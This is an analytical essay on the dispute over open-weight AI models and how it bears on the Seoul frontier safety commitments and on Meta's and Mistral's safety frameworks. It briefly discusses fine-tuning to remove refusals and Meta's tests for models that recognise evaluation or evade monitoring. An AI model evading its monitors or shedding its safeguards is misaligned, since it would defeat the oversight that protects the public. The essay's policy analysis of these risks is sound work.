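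Open weights also disperse only some kinds of power. A company that has downloaded Llama can keep running it without Meta. But Meta said it released Llama partly because small organisations could not afford to train such models, and those organisations would still depend on Meta or another wealthy developer for a better one. Surman and François admitted that companies could twist open source "to further consolidate power", and wanted governments to enforce competition law and stop large companies from buying up their rivals. These measures would reduce the concentration of power whether or not anyone published the weights of the most dangerous models.

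### Were the extreme risks speculative?

The critics argued that the extreme risks were unlikely or far off, and that discussing them drew attention away from harms already happening. They did not separate these two claims.

Like Meta, researchers who study AI's effects on society made the first claim. In July 2023, Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). This was one of the few points on which she and Meta's leadership agreed.

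If LeCun was right that machines have no drive to dominate, they may be less likely to turn on people, but a person could still use one for an attack. The British papers' concern about publishing weights rested largely on that kind of misuse. LeCun's other point, that the models of 2023 could not plan or reason, is relevant to misuse because such models would be less useful to an attacker. But the British government was mainly worried about later models.

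Hassabis therefore answered that he did not want to start the discussion "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He told CNBC that companies and governments had to deal with all three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term difficulty of keeping very capable systems under control. His argument about timing is a reasonable case for early research and planning. It is less clear that it justifies early restrictions, which could do harm of their own if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

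According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun thought hypothetical dangers were distracting people from real ones, including the exploitation of workers. Some people who did not share Meta's optimism agreed. Martin gave an example from his own field, recalling that governments had once warned, in good faith, of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. But Gizmodo made a similar complaint about LeCun, accusing him of ignoring the disruption AI had already caused when he told the Financial Times that it was too early to regulate.

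Opponents of this view denied that people had to choose between current and future harms. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had called for a pause in developing powerful AI, said during the summit that the quarrel was "starting to melt away" because people worried about extinction had realised they needed allies among those warning of immediate harms. Platformer cites a Bloomberg report that most participants in the closed sessions had converged on nearer-term problems. The head of Partnership on AI, a group of companies and charities that works on responsible AI, chaired one of the discussions and found that participants also wanted to avoid choosing between the two kinds of harm.

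So extreme risks do not seem to have crowded out all other topics at Bletchley Park, but they may have had more effect on British policy. In February 2024 the House of Lords committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term security and social risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Neither source shows how much money or official time would have gone to present harms if ministers had chosen a different theme.

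### Should rules cover uses or models?

Advocates who wanted rules to cover uses had different rules in mind. LeCun opposed rules on research and development but included "product regulations" among the forces he trusted to keep AI safe. Mensch also opposed duties on finished general-purpose models because he saw such models as tools without a purpose of their own. Cihon said that "regulation is needed today", but wanted it to depend on how risky the use was, with the same close scrutiny for open and proprietary systems.

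Platformer illustrates the idea with hammers, though its writer calls the comparison too glib. A government could license everyone who buys a hammer, or let anyone buy one and prosecute people who commit assault. Most people use hammers to build things, so the second policy does more good. Supporters of this view objected to the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October because it singled out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They considered the threshold arbitrary because it measures the size of the training run, not what anyone does with the model.

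The approach works well where a company uses AI for an identifiable purpose. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can test it, keep records and pay compensation, and whether the underlying model is open makes little difference to the patient. But a rule about uses is less effective against someone who does not intend to obey it. Prosecuting someone after a serious biological attack would be a poor substitute for preventing it, and a developer that has published its weights cannot see who is preparing to misuse them.

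The comparison with C has a related weakness. Someone who wants to write malware in C must already know how, because the language doesn't supply that knowledge. Mistral 7B could provide instructions for making a bomb. Mensch might reply that a determined person can find the same instructions elsewhere, which is often true and raises Cihon's question about marginal risk. Whether a model is like a programming language depends on what it adds to the other tools people have, and this may change as models improve.

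Relying on the companies that build applications also demands a lot of them. New America, a Washington think tank sympathetic to the Joint Statement, criticised Meta on this point in *Responsible Use* (2023), saying that Meta's guide for Llama 2 placed "a huge amount of trust" in developers and gave them advice that was often too vague. Even well-meaning developers might struggle, because they would have to anticipate misuse, try it out themselves and adjust several layers of the system without making it useless. *Responsible Use* suggested building applications for narrow purposes, so that a chatbot for comparing colleges could refuse questions about anything else.

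Meta had already lost control over who used its first LLaMA model when the weights, which it had tried to limit to selected researchers, leaked online and spread far beyond them. Fortune (2023) reported that two US senators wrote to the company in June 2023 to ask whether the release had been irresponsible. The leak gave opponents of open release an example of how little a restriction on users achieves once the weights are public. It also helped supporters of open release, because it showed that a developer can keep its promise to restrict a model only if its security holds.

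### Divisions among the advocates

The people who signed the Joint Statement disagreed about how much to regulate AI. Ng thought no regulation was better than what governments were proposing in 2023. LeCun and Mensch accepted some rules on products or uses but opposed regulating research or general-purpose models.

Mozilla wanted both openness and firm rules. Surman and François called for laws that protect people from harm and hold companies accountable, and they praised Biden's executive order, which many in the technology industry disliked. On 8 November, Surman gave US senators a written submission on protecting privacy and assigning liability for harm caused by AI (Surman, 2023, in *AI Insight Forum*). The Mozilla Foundation later asked the public, in *Sign the Petition*, to support "enforceable regulations" and reject self-regulation.

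The other signatories included Amba Kak of AI Now, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the researchers Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, all known for work on harms that AI systems already cause. They had little reason to want lighter regulation for Meta. Birhane later led *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study with Angius and other colleagues that examines how the AI industry influences regulation and how governments go along with it.

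Both groups opposed licences for developing models. Surman and François quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licensing would increase concentration and might make the risks worse. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, jointly wrote that the White House and Congress should use "great caution" in considering whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla 2024). Mozilla's position was close to wanting strict rules on privacy, liability and competition but almost no limits on release.

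Open-weight developers and open-source advocates agreed less about what developers should do voluntarily. Representatives of Hugging Face, the Open Source Initiative and Mistral signed the same statement, but Hugging Face recommended licences that forbid harmful uses, while the Open Source Initiative did not count such licences as open source. Mistral had released its first model under a licence without such restrictions.

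### Commercial interests on both sides

Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it could give a model away without losing its main product. Perrigo credits Meta's open releases with winning over software developers, attracting AI specialists and pressuring rivals that sold access to their models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests a longer-term plan in which Llama would become a common base for other companies' applications, as Google's Android did for smartphones, and Meta would earn money from services built around it.

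None of this shows that LeCun was insincere. The Decoder's article notes that he could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he later described weekly debates among Meta's leaders over Llama 2. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, another executive, argued hard for release before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. This suggests that he believed in openness before it became company policy, though the account is his own.

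For Mistral, openness was a way into the market. The company had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch, and Mensch told the Sifted Summit that many European customers would not want to rely on American suppliers. "There is a geographical stake here that we are willing to exploit," he said. He also thought customers would trust a model more if they could inspect and change it. He believed application makers should answer for safety, which would have moved some of the cost from Mistral to its customers. The venture capital firm a16z later announced an investment in Mistral, and a16z partner Anjney Midha also signed the Joint Statement.

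The closed laboratories had the opposite interest, because they sold access to models they had spent heavily to train, and a free alternative of similar quality would lower the price they could charge. Chatham House quotes OpenAI's admission in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", and notes that Mistral decided in early 2024 not to publish the weights of Mistral Large. Critics wondered whether such decisions had as much to do with money as with safety.

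## Did the openness dispute shape the company commitments made at Seoul?

The Seoul commitments suited companies that publish their models' weights. Signatories promised to protect unreleased weights from theft but accepted no limit specific to open release, and Meta and Mistral both signed. However, the phrase about unreleased weights dates from July 2023, before the first summit, and seems to have come into the Seoul text with the rest of an American list of commitments. Nobody who negotiated either text appears to have said publicly why the promise covers only unreleased weights, so any influence from openness advocates can only be inferred from the wording.

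### The White House wording of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, the same month Meta released Llama 2, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third, the companies promised to invest in security against hackers and disloyal insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

Under the full text, available in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), a company would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff who needed it for their jobs, and store the weights securely "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". A developer that decides to publish its weights has sanctioned the release, so Meta could sign the commitment and go on publishing Llama.

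The White House's press summary, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), went slightly further. In it, the companies agreed that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". This was the closest the July documents came to a rule about open release. It required companies to consider the risks, but not to keep a model private if the risks were serious.

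Four days later, Kahn (2023) reported in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge* that he had asked Meta how the pledge fitted with its support for open source. A spokesperson replied that wide access lets an open community keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and that Meta had tested Llama 2's guardrails with its own and outside experts. Kahn objected that such guardrails would not last once the weights were public. He expected Meta to publish future models and say that it had considered the security risks.

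He also thought that another leak like that of the first LLaMA model would clearly break the pledge. This is less certain, because where the companies' promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released by then. The first LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, so leaking a similar model might not have broken the pledge.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Ee and O'Brien called the lack of detail on open-sourcing one of the most notable omissions. The seven companies had not said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights, or how safety test results would affect that decision. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited misuse. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the companies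 had reached no consensus. They do not claim to have seen the negotiations, but disagreement among the companies is a plausible reason for the omission.

### Meta's submission and the testing statement at Bletchley

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies. Meta answered several of the questions by citing the White House commitments. On security, it quoted their language about "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and promised the same measures, including restricted access and secure storage. The promise covered only frontier systems as the White House had defined them, a definition that excluded Llama 2.

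Elsewhere in the submission, Meta defended open release, saying that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the past decade and that thousands of outside contributors helped find and reduce risks. But it wrote that "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", a more guarded position than Yann LeCun was taking in public that autumn. Meta did not explain how it would recognise an unsuitable model, or name a level of danger at which it would keep one private.

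The submission shows how Meta reconciled the two positions. Meta keeps a model's weights secret and protects them during development, then tests the model and decides whether to publish them. Its tests of whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons had produced only "marginal" findings, which Meta said it had mitigated. After release, users could report faults, dangerous outputs and breaches of the licence through four channels. Those reports could help Meta improve its next model, but not fix the copies already in use.

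In the UK government's statement on safety testing, which counted Meta and Mistral among the "industry leaders", companies and governments agreed that developers should rigorously assess new models before and after deploying them. They did not mention published weights, which a developer cannot withdraw, or discuss what the developer should do if a test after deployment found a danger in such a model.

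One passage in the Seoul commitments partly matched the view of Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that whoever builds the application is responsible for making AI safe. In it, the companies agreed that deployers and users also have responsibility for safe use. But the commitments made developers responsible for testing their models and reducing the risks, which Mensch had wanted to leave largely to others.

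Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024, less than a month before the Seoul summit.

### What the 16 companies promised

The commitments of 21 May 2024 have two parts, and only the second was largely new. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text. In the first part, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and affirmed a list of eight current best practices. These match the eight White House commitments in the same order and in much the same words, including those about "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

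Eight numbered commitments follow. The first four deal with the risks of particular models.

Under Commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where and how they will deploy it, how people might foreseeably misuse it, and how well its safeguards work. For an open-weight developer, foreseeable misuse includes fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, so testing only the unmodified model would leave the assessment incomplete, although the text does not make this explicit.

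Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced that risk. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to the thresholds. It should seek advice from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate.

A note at the end of the text says companies may base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, "deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. An open-weight developer could use this freedom to set a stricter threshold for models that anyone can download and alter, or a looser one by arguing that a new release adds little to the risk from models already in circulation.

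Under Commitment III, companies explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds. Its two examples are changing how the system behaves and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". An open-weight developer can do both, but they help less once the model is public, because the weights no longer need protection from theft and users can reverse many changes in behaviour.

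Under Commitment IV, companies set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may continue to develop and deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds". If nothing can keep the risks low enough, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The text does not define "deploy", so a company might argue that publishing weights is not deployment, but its case would be weak. The British government's guidance before Bletchley had given open-sourcing as an example of irreversible deployment. When the Seoul summit closed, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' task as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

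Commitment IV therefore applies to open models. The companies have promised not to publish a frontier model's weights if they judge that doing so would create an intolerable risk that they cannot reduce. In 2023 the White House had only asked companies to consider the risks before releasing weights.

The other duties fit closed models better. Under Commitment V, companies monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate and add more "as needed". A developer that has published its weights can add safeguards only to its next version. But the text does not require companies to keep the ability to withdraw a model, or to try a limited release before an irreversible one.

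The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. A company whose open models are slightly behind the best closed ones could say its open models aren't covered. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The governments in Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but had not done so when the companies signed.

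### One model, two kinds of release

A hypothetical model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its testers write 100 problems that such a person would have to solve and could not solve with a search engine or the models already available. In its safety framework, the company says that the risk is intolerable if people can use the model to solve more than 10. (All the figures here are invented.)

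The company then considers two ways to release the model. It could offer it through its own service, or publish the weights.

| Commitment | Through the company's service | As downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess | Testers try to misuse the model as a customer might, with filters and monitoring switched on. They solve 3 problems. | Testers fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and run it without filters. They solve 60. |
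| II. Compare with the threshold | 3 is below the limit of 10. | 60 is far above the limit. |
| III. Reduce the risk | The company keeps the filters up to date, bans people who misuse the service and guards the weights against theft. | The company retrains the model without most of the dangerous biology. After fine-tuning, testers solve 20. |
| IV. Decide | The company launches the service. | The company keeps the weights private, because 20 is still above the limit. |

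The model starts with the same abilities in both columns. The assessments diverge at Commitment I because the company has to test what each kind of user could do with the model. If testers had solved only 2 problems with the retrained model, the company could have published it. So the commitments would prevent the open release of some frontier models but not others.

The service's low score also depends on nobody stealing the weights. A thief could fine-tune the model to get the version that solves 60 problems, so the security controls in Commitment III matter a great deal for a closed model.

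Now suppose retraining had brought the score down to 6 and the company had published the weights. A year later, users connect the model to better tools and can solve 14 problems. The company can warn people and refrain from publishing a more capable version, but the existing copies stay in use. The test in Commitment IV is whether the risks would *stay* below the threshold, so a careful developer might decide that 6 was too close to 10 for an irreversible release. The company decides how wide a margin to leave.

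A less careful developer could publish the model that scored 20. It might write its threshold to cover only the model as released, with refusals in place, and not test a fine-tuned version. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to consider foreseeable misuse, but no outside body can reject the framework.

A company could also wait for a rival to publish an equally capable model. The 100 problems are ones that existing tools do not solve, so most of them would then drop off the list. The score might fall from 20 to 5 without any change to the company's own model. A defender of open release could argue that withholding this second model would protect almost nobody. But if each company uses the previous release to justify its own, the total risk can rise even though no single release crosses a threshold.

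### Did the advocates cause the wording?

The case that open-weight developers influenced the commitments starts with the signatories, which include Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The institute's chief executive said that it was "committed to open source its large language models". Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Llama 3 as open source and repeated that "democratizing access" was essential for innovation. Both statements appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which has no comment from Mistral. They suggest that two of the open-weight developers saw no conflict between the pledges and their business, but signing the pledges does not show that a company helped shape them.

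Meta probably had more opportunity to affect the White House text. It was one of the seven companies that signed, and it said in its Bletchley submission that the American commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies". It had just published Llama 2, so it had an obvious reason to oppose any promise to keep all weights secret. But any such influence would have come from Meta's part in private talks rather than from the public dispute over the summits, which came later. The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness was published three months after the White House commitments.

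The word "unreleased" also has a simpler explanation. The third White House commitment was about theft and leaks, and a company cannot protect weights from theft once it has published them. Even an opponent of open release would probably have used the word when drafting that commitment.

The Seoul drafters seem to have copied the whole list of American commitments, so the phrase about weights is poor evidence of a fight over that phrase. The American government had consulted Britain, South Korea and France about its July 2023 commitments, according to the press summary in AGORA. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Britain and South Korea therefore already had a list of accepted practices when they needed one the following spring,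 and the UK government said that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones.

Commitment III is a somewhat better test because it was newly written. The drafters could have asked for security controls on "model weights" in general, but they again wrote "unreleased", this time without "proprietary". They may have chosen this wording to leave room for open developers, though the explanation attached to the White House commitment had also used "unreleased" alone, and the point about theft applies here too.

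The omissions from the Seoul text are more suggestive. It does not repeat the advice in *Emerging processes* to start with reversible deployment, or the warning that some models might remain riskier in open form. Objections from open-weight developers could explain this, but so could the difference in format. *Emerging processes* was a long catalogue of methods, while the Seoul text is a short list of outcomes that companies may reach in their own ways. The Seoul text also omits subjects that had little to do with the openness dispute. For example, Meta's submission had a long passage on training data, but the Seoul commitments do not include reporting on training data.

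The flexible thresholds do not suggest the influence of Meta or Mistral in particular, either. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said that her company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. OpenAI had adopted its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and a single threshold for every company might have forced it to rewrite it. Companies with closed models therefore had their own reasons to want flexibility, and a government that wanted 16 signatures from several continents had a reason to offer it.

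The governments may not have been seeking limits on open release. Oliver Dowden had said at Bletchley that there was a very high bar for restricting open source. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy reported that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions on models with widely available weights, though it said officials should keep monitoring the dangers (covered in Fortune, 2024). The agency had started its work the previous autumn, and the negotiators did not have its conclusion, but the report suggests that the US government was unlikely to have pushed for a ban.

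Andrew Ng, one of the sharpest critics of the safety framing, spoke at a forum held alongside the Seoul summit. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded, says some large companies were still lobbying for safety measures that would hamper open source and smaller competitors. It also says few of the government leaders there appeared to worry much about an AI takeover, which it classes among "science-fiction risks". The article names none of the companies or leaders, and Ng was himself arguing for rules on applications rather than on the technology. If the article is right, some companies wanted tighter limits and governments were not persuaded, but that doesn't show whether the openness campaign changed the governments' minds or whether they had never been inclined to restrict open models.

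Other parts of the text suited people worried about severe risks. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, praised the agreement to set "red lines". Meta had named no such line in its submission six months earlier, but at Seoul it agreed to publish one. Openness advocates would probably not have added a promise that could stop a release if they had controlled the drafting.

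Open-weight developers may have affected the text less directly, because the hosts needed them to sign. A duty to be able to withdraw any deployed model would have ruled out publishing a frontier model's weights, which was central to Meta's strategy. The British government presented the number and range of signatories as the main achievement of the summit's first day, a claim that would have been harder to make without Meta, the largest open-weight developer. The drafters could have foreseen Meta's objection and never proposed such a duty. In that case, Meta and Mistral would have limited the commitments without having to argue against it.

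The organisations that had made the public case for openness had less chance to bargain in this way. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla were not among the 16 signatories. The hosts were collecting promises from companies that build frontier models, so they did not need the support of campaigners or of a website that distributes other people's models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, counted 20 signatories that April, including the chip maker Nvidia.

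Earlier drafts of the Seoul text would be the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. If a draft contained a limit on open release that was removed after Meta or Mistral objected, the case for direct influence would be strong. If no draft contained such a limit, the governments probably never tried to impose one.

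## What did Meta and Mistral do after signing?

Meta and Mistral had both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Meta published one on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and a heavily revised version in April 2026. Mistral missed the deadline and still had not published one in mid-2026. Meta's framework left plenty of room for open release. The company later kept its leading model closed, but does not seem to have given the framework as its reason.

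### How did Meta's framework work?

Meta announced the framework in the post *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) and linked it to the Seoul promise. The post opened by defending open source, which Meta called "not optional" and essential to American leadership in AI.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates version 1.1 of the framework to 14 July 2025. Meta still called it its "first iteration" and left it out of a later change log, so it was probably a light revision of the February text.

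Some companies set their thresholds by what a model can do. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) starts instead from the disasters it wants to prevent, on the grounds that these change less than the technology does. It names six. Three involve cyberattacks or fraud, and three involve chemical or biological weapons. To be included, a disaster had to meet four conditions:

- Meta could trace a plausible route to it.
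- The harm would be devastating and on a large scale.
- People could not already cause it with existing tools.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta then works from the disaster back to the model:

1. Staff and outside experts describe threat scenarios that might be enough to cause the disaster. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex chemical or biological work.
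2. They list the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry.
3. They test the model for those abilities. If it has them, they test further, sometimes with uplift studies. These compare people who have the model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.
4. They assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work.

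The results place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Test | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant help towards a threat scenario | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the kind of release |
| High | The model gives significant help but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Keep it from release, restrict access to a core research team and try to bring the risk down to moderate |
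| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned use | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

"Uniquely enable" has a strict definition. A model is critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Development would not necessarily stop permanently. Meta would first look for other barriers to the disaster. For example, an attacker might be able to make a pathogen but have no way to spread it. In that case, Meta would add a scenario to the framework about spreading the pathogen and test the model again, which could lower the model's risk rating to high. If no such barrier existed, development would not resume until Meta found adequate safeguards.

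Meta set no separate threshold for open models. It said its testing would take the planned release into account, including tools that others might add to the model. For any model below the critical risk threshold, it would also weigh the benefits of release, though it admitted that this judgment would be partly subjective. It counted independent assessment among the benefits of publishing weights, and wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the framework's procedures.

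### Were the tests too easy to pass?

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping its promise but objected that it had considered only misuse. Experts already expected AI agents to be a major trend of 2025, but Meta had not asked how agents might cause a catastrophe.

Meta's framework covered fewer kinds of risk than most of the twelve compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only Meta and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, limited their frameworks to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered AI that speeds up AI research. But Meta's framework was one of six that contained all nine elements METR looked for, including conditions for halting both release and development, which some of the others lacked.

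The Center for AI Policy also found it unclear how to interpret "uniquely". Suppose Meta trains a model that can guide a small group through making a known chemical weapon, and a rival has already published a model that can do the same. The attack could happen without Meta's model, so the model is not critical. It does not fit the definition of high either, because that level is for models that do not enable a scenario at all. Since people in the control group of an uplift study may use existing AI models, testers might find that Meta's model adds little and rate it moderate, which would allow Meta to release it.

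Basing a release decision on marginal risk is reasonable, though. If anyone can download the rival's model, withholding Meta's would deny it to researchers and businesses and probably prevent very few attacks, so a framework that blocked the release would be flawed.

This is a good argument for comparing models with existing tools, but a weaker one for the word "uniquely". A new model could add marginal risk by making an attack much cheaper or more likely to succeed, even if the attack were possible without it. The result also depends on which models are compared. A closed model whose developer filters requests and bans people who misuse it is less useful to an attacker than a similar model with downloadable weights, so its existence does not make the open release harmless. In Meta's favour, it used the "uniquely" test only to decide whether to stop development, and significant help to an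 attacker was enough to block a release.

Meta was vaguer about its safeguards. Its examples were fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, screening users by location or against sanctions lists, and releasing a model in stages. The first three do little once the weights are public, and staged release helps only until the last stage. Even at the critical level, Meta promised to protect against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

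Meta also gave no numbers for "significant" help, because it thought the science of testing was not yet good enough, and left the judgement to senior staff. It may well have been right about the science in early 2025, but without numbers outsiders could not check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes a study by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. The study found vague thresholds at every company, including closed developers such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave no company more than a B-minus. Ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments.

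### What changed in the 2026 version?

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it calls version 2. The new text addresses several of the criticisms. It adds loss of control as a third area of risk, with tests of whether a model can recognise that it is being evaluated or evade the systems that monitor it.

It also changes the main test from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", which it defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Uniquely enabling the outcome remains one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level.

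Meta also made a less conspicuous change to the baseline for judging risk. In version 1.1, a disaster counted only if people could not cause it with existing tools and resources. In version 2, it counts if they could not cause it with those tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta could therefore no longer point to the rival's model in the chemical weapon example, and its own model would probably be rated high risk. The change is incomplete, because Meta still defines uplift studies as giving the control group existing AI models.

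Meta softened the consequences of reaching a risk level. According to its change log, the consequence for critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names Meta among four companies that weakened or dropped promises to pause if they approached their own red lines. The other three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had not favoured open release as Meta had.

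Some of the difference is in the labels. Meta still says it will deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, and it sets a similar condition for developing a critical-risk model. But under version 1.1, staff had to stop before looking for safeguards, whereas under version 2 they can expect to continue if the safeguards work.

Version 2 is more demanding for open models in that, before publishing weights, Meta must consider attackers who can retrain the model. Its testers will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, and may test a version that doesn't refuse requests. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, Meta will find it very hard to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and still publish the weights, unless it can keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge.

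Meta now also gives some numerical thresholds. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta treats it as high-risk until harder tests are complete. As an example of its standard for biological weapons, Meta says a model should refuse or safely answer a set of dangerous questions at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical adversarial attacks. The 40 per cent figure is low, though Meta says it may raise the standard for more capable models.

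It also treats any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations as frontier AI, the same threshold that critics of President Biden's executive order had called arbitrary.

Meta became more guarded about openness. It still sees value in publishing weights, but version 2 of its Framework drops the statement that "we intend to continue to openly release models". In its place, Meta lists transparency as a benefit of sharing research papers, safety reports and, "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework, model weights". Where version 1.1 said that open-sourcing advanced models lets the wider community assess them, version 2 says this is possible "when open sourcing models". The change log mentions neither edit.

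### Why did Meta close its leading model?

The new wording appeared a day before Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, without the model's weights. Fortune (2026) traces the change of policy to 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, then rebuilt Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. People can use Muse Spark in Meta's app, and developers can use the newest version through an API.

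Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 6 April, before the launch, that Meta planned to offer open versions of the new models eventually. According to its sources, Meta first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the models did not "add new levels of safety risk". The first reason was commercial, and the second was close to the idea of marginal risk. Mark Zuckerberg had given a similar warning in his July 2025 open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

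In August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a media campaign around the release that emphasised competition with Chinese companies. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that American open-source models should be "the best globally", and that this required removing hurdles that made it harder to compete. Meta had made much the same national argument when it introduced its framework in February 2025.

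Neither Axios's sources nor Zuckerberg, in the passages Fortune quotes, mentions the framework. The concern about added risk is compatible with it, but Meta could have had that concern without any framework. Version 2 is also unlikely to have caused the decision, because Meta was already preparing to keep parts of the new models proprietary when that version came out. Meta may have changed the sentence on openness to fit a policy it had already adopted.

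In version 2 of its framework, Meta promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, explaining the test results and the reasons for the decision. Such a report could provide better evidence of why Meta kept Muse Spark closed. If it showed that the model was acceptable as a service but too dangerous to release with open weights, the framework would have served the purpose of the Seoul commitments. Without that evidence, competition and the cost of the new strategy explain the closure at least as well as safety does.

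### What has Mistral published?

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline for the frameworks as 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit in Paris, where Mistral is based. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford applauded new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI but found Mistral's "nowhere to be seen". He was more worried that nobody seemed to care, because voluntary promises depend on people shaming the companies that break them.

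Mistral had still not published a framework in December 2025, according to METR. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked the company last of nine, with an F, and told it to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". The institute also said that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks from frontier AI. The institute campaigns on those risks, and Mistral did not answer its survey, so the grade is partly a judgement about priorities, but the lack of a framework is a fact on which METR and the institute agree.

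Mistral publishes technical documentation, but it covers different subjects and also has gaps. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosure of how it collects training data from the web. Mistral described a program that visits pages when users ask questions, but did not describe any crawler used for training.

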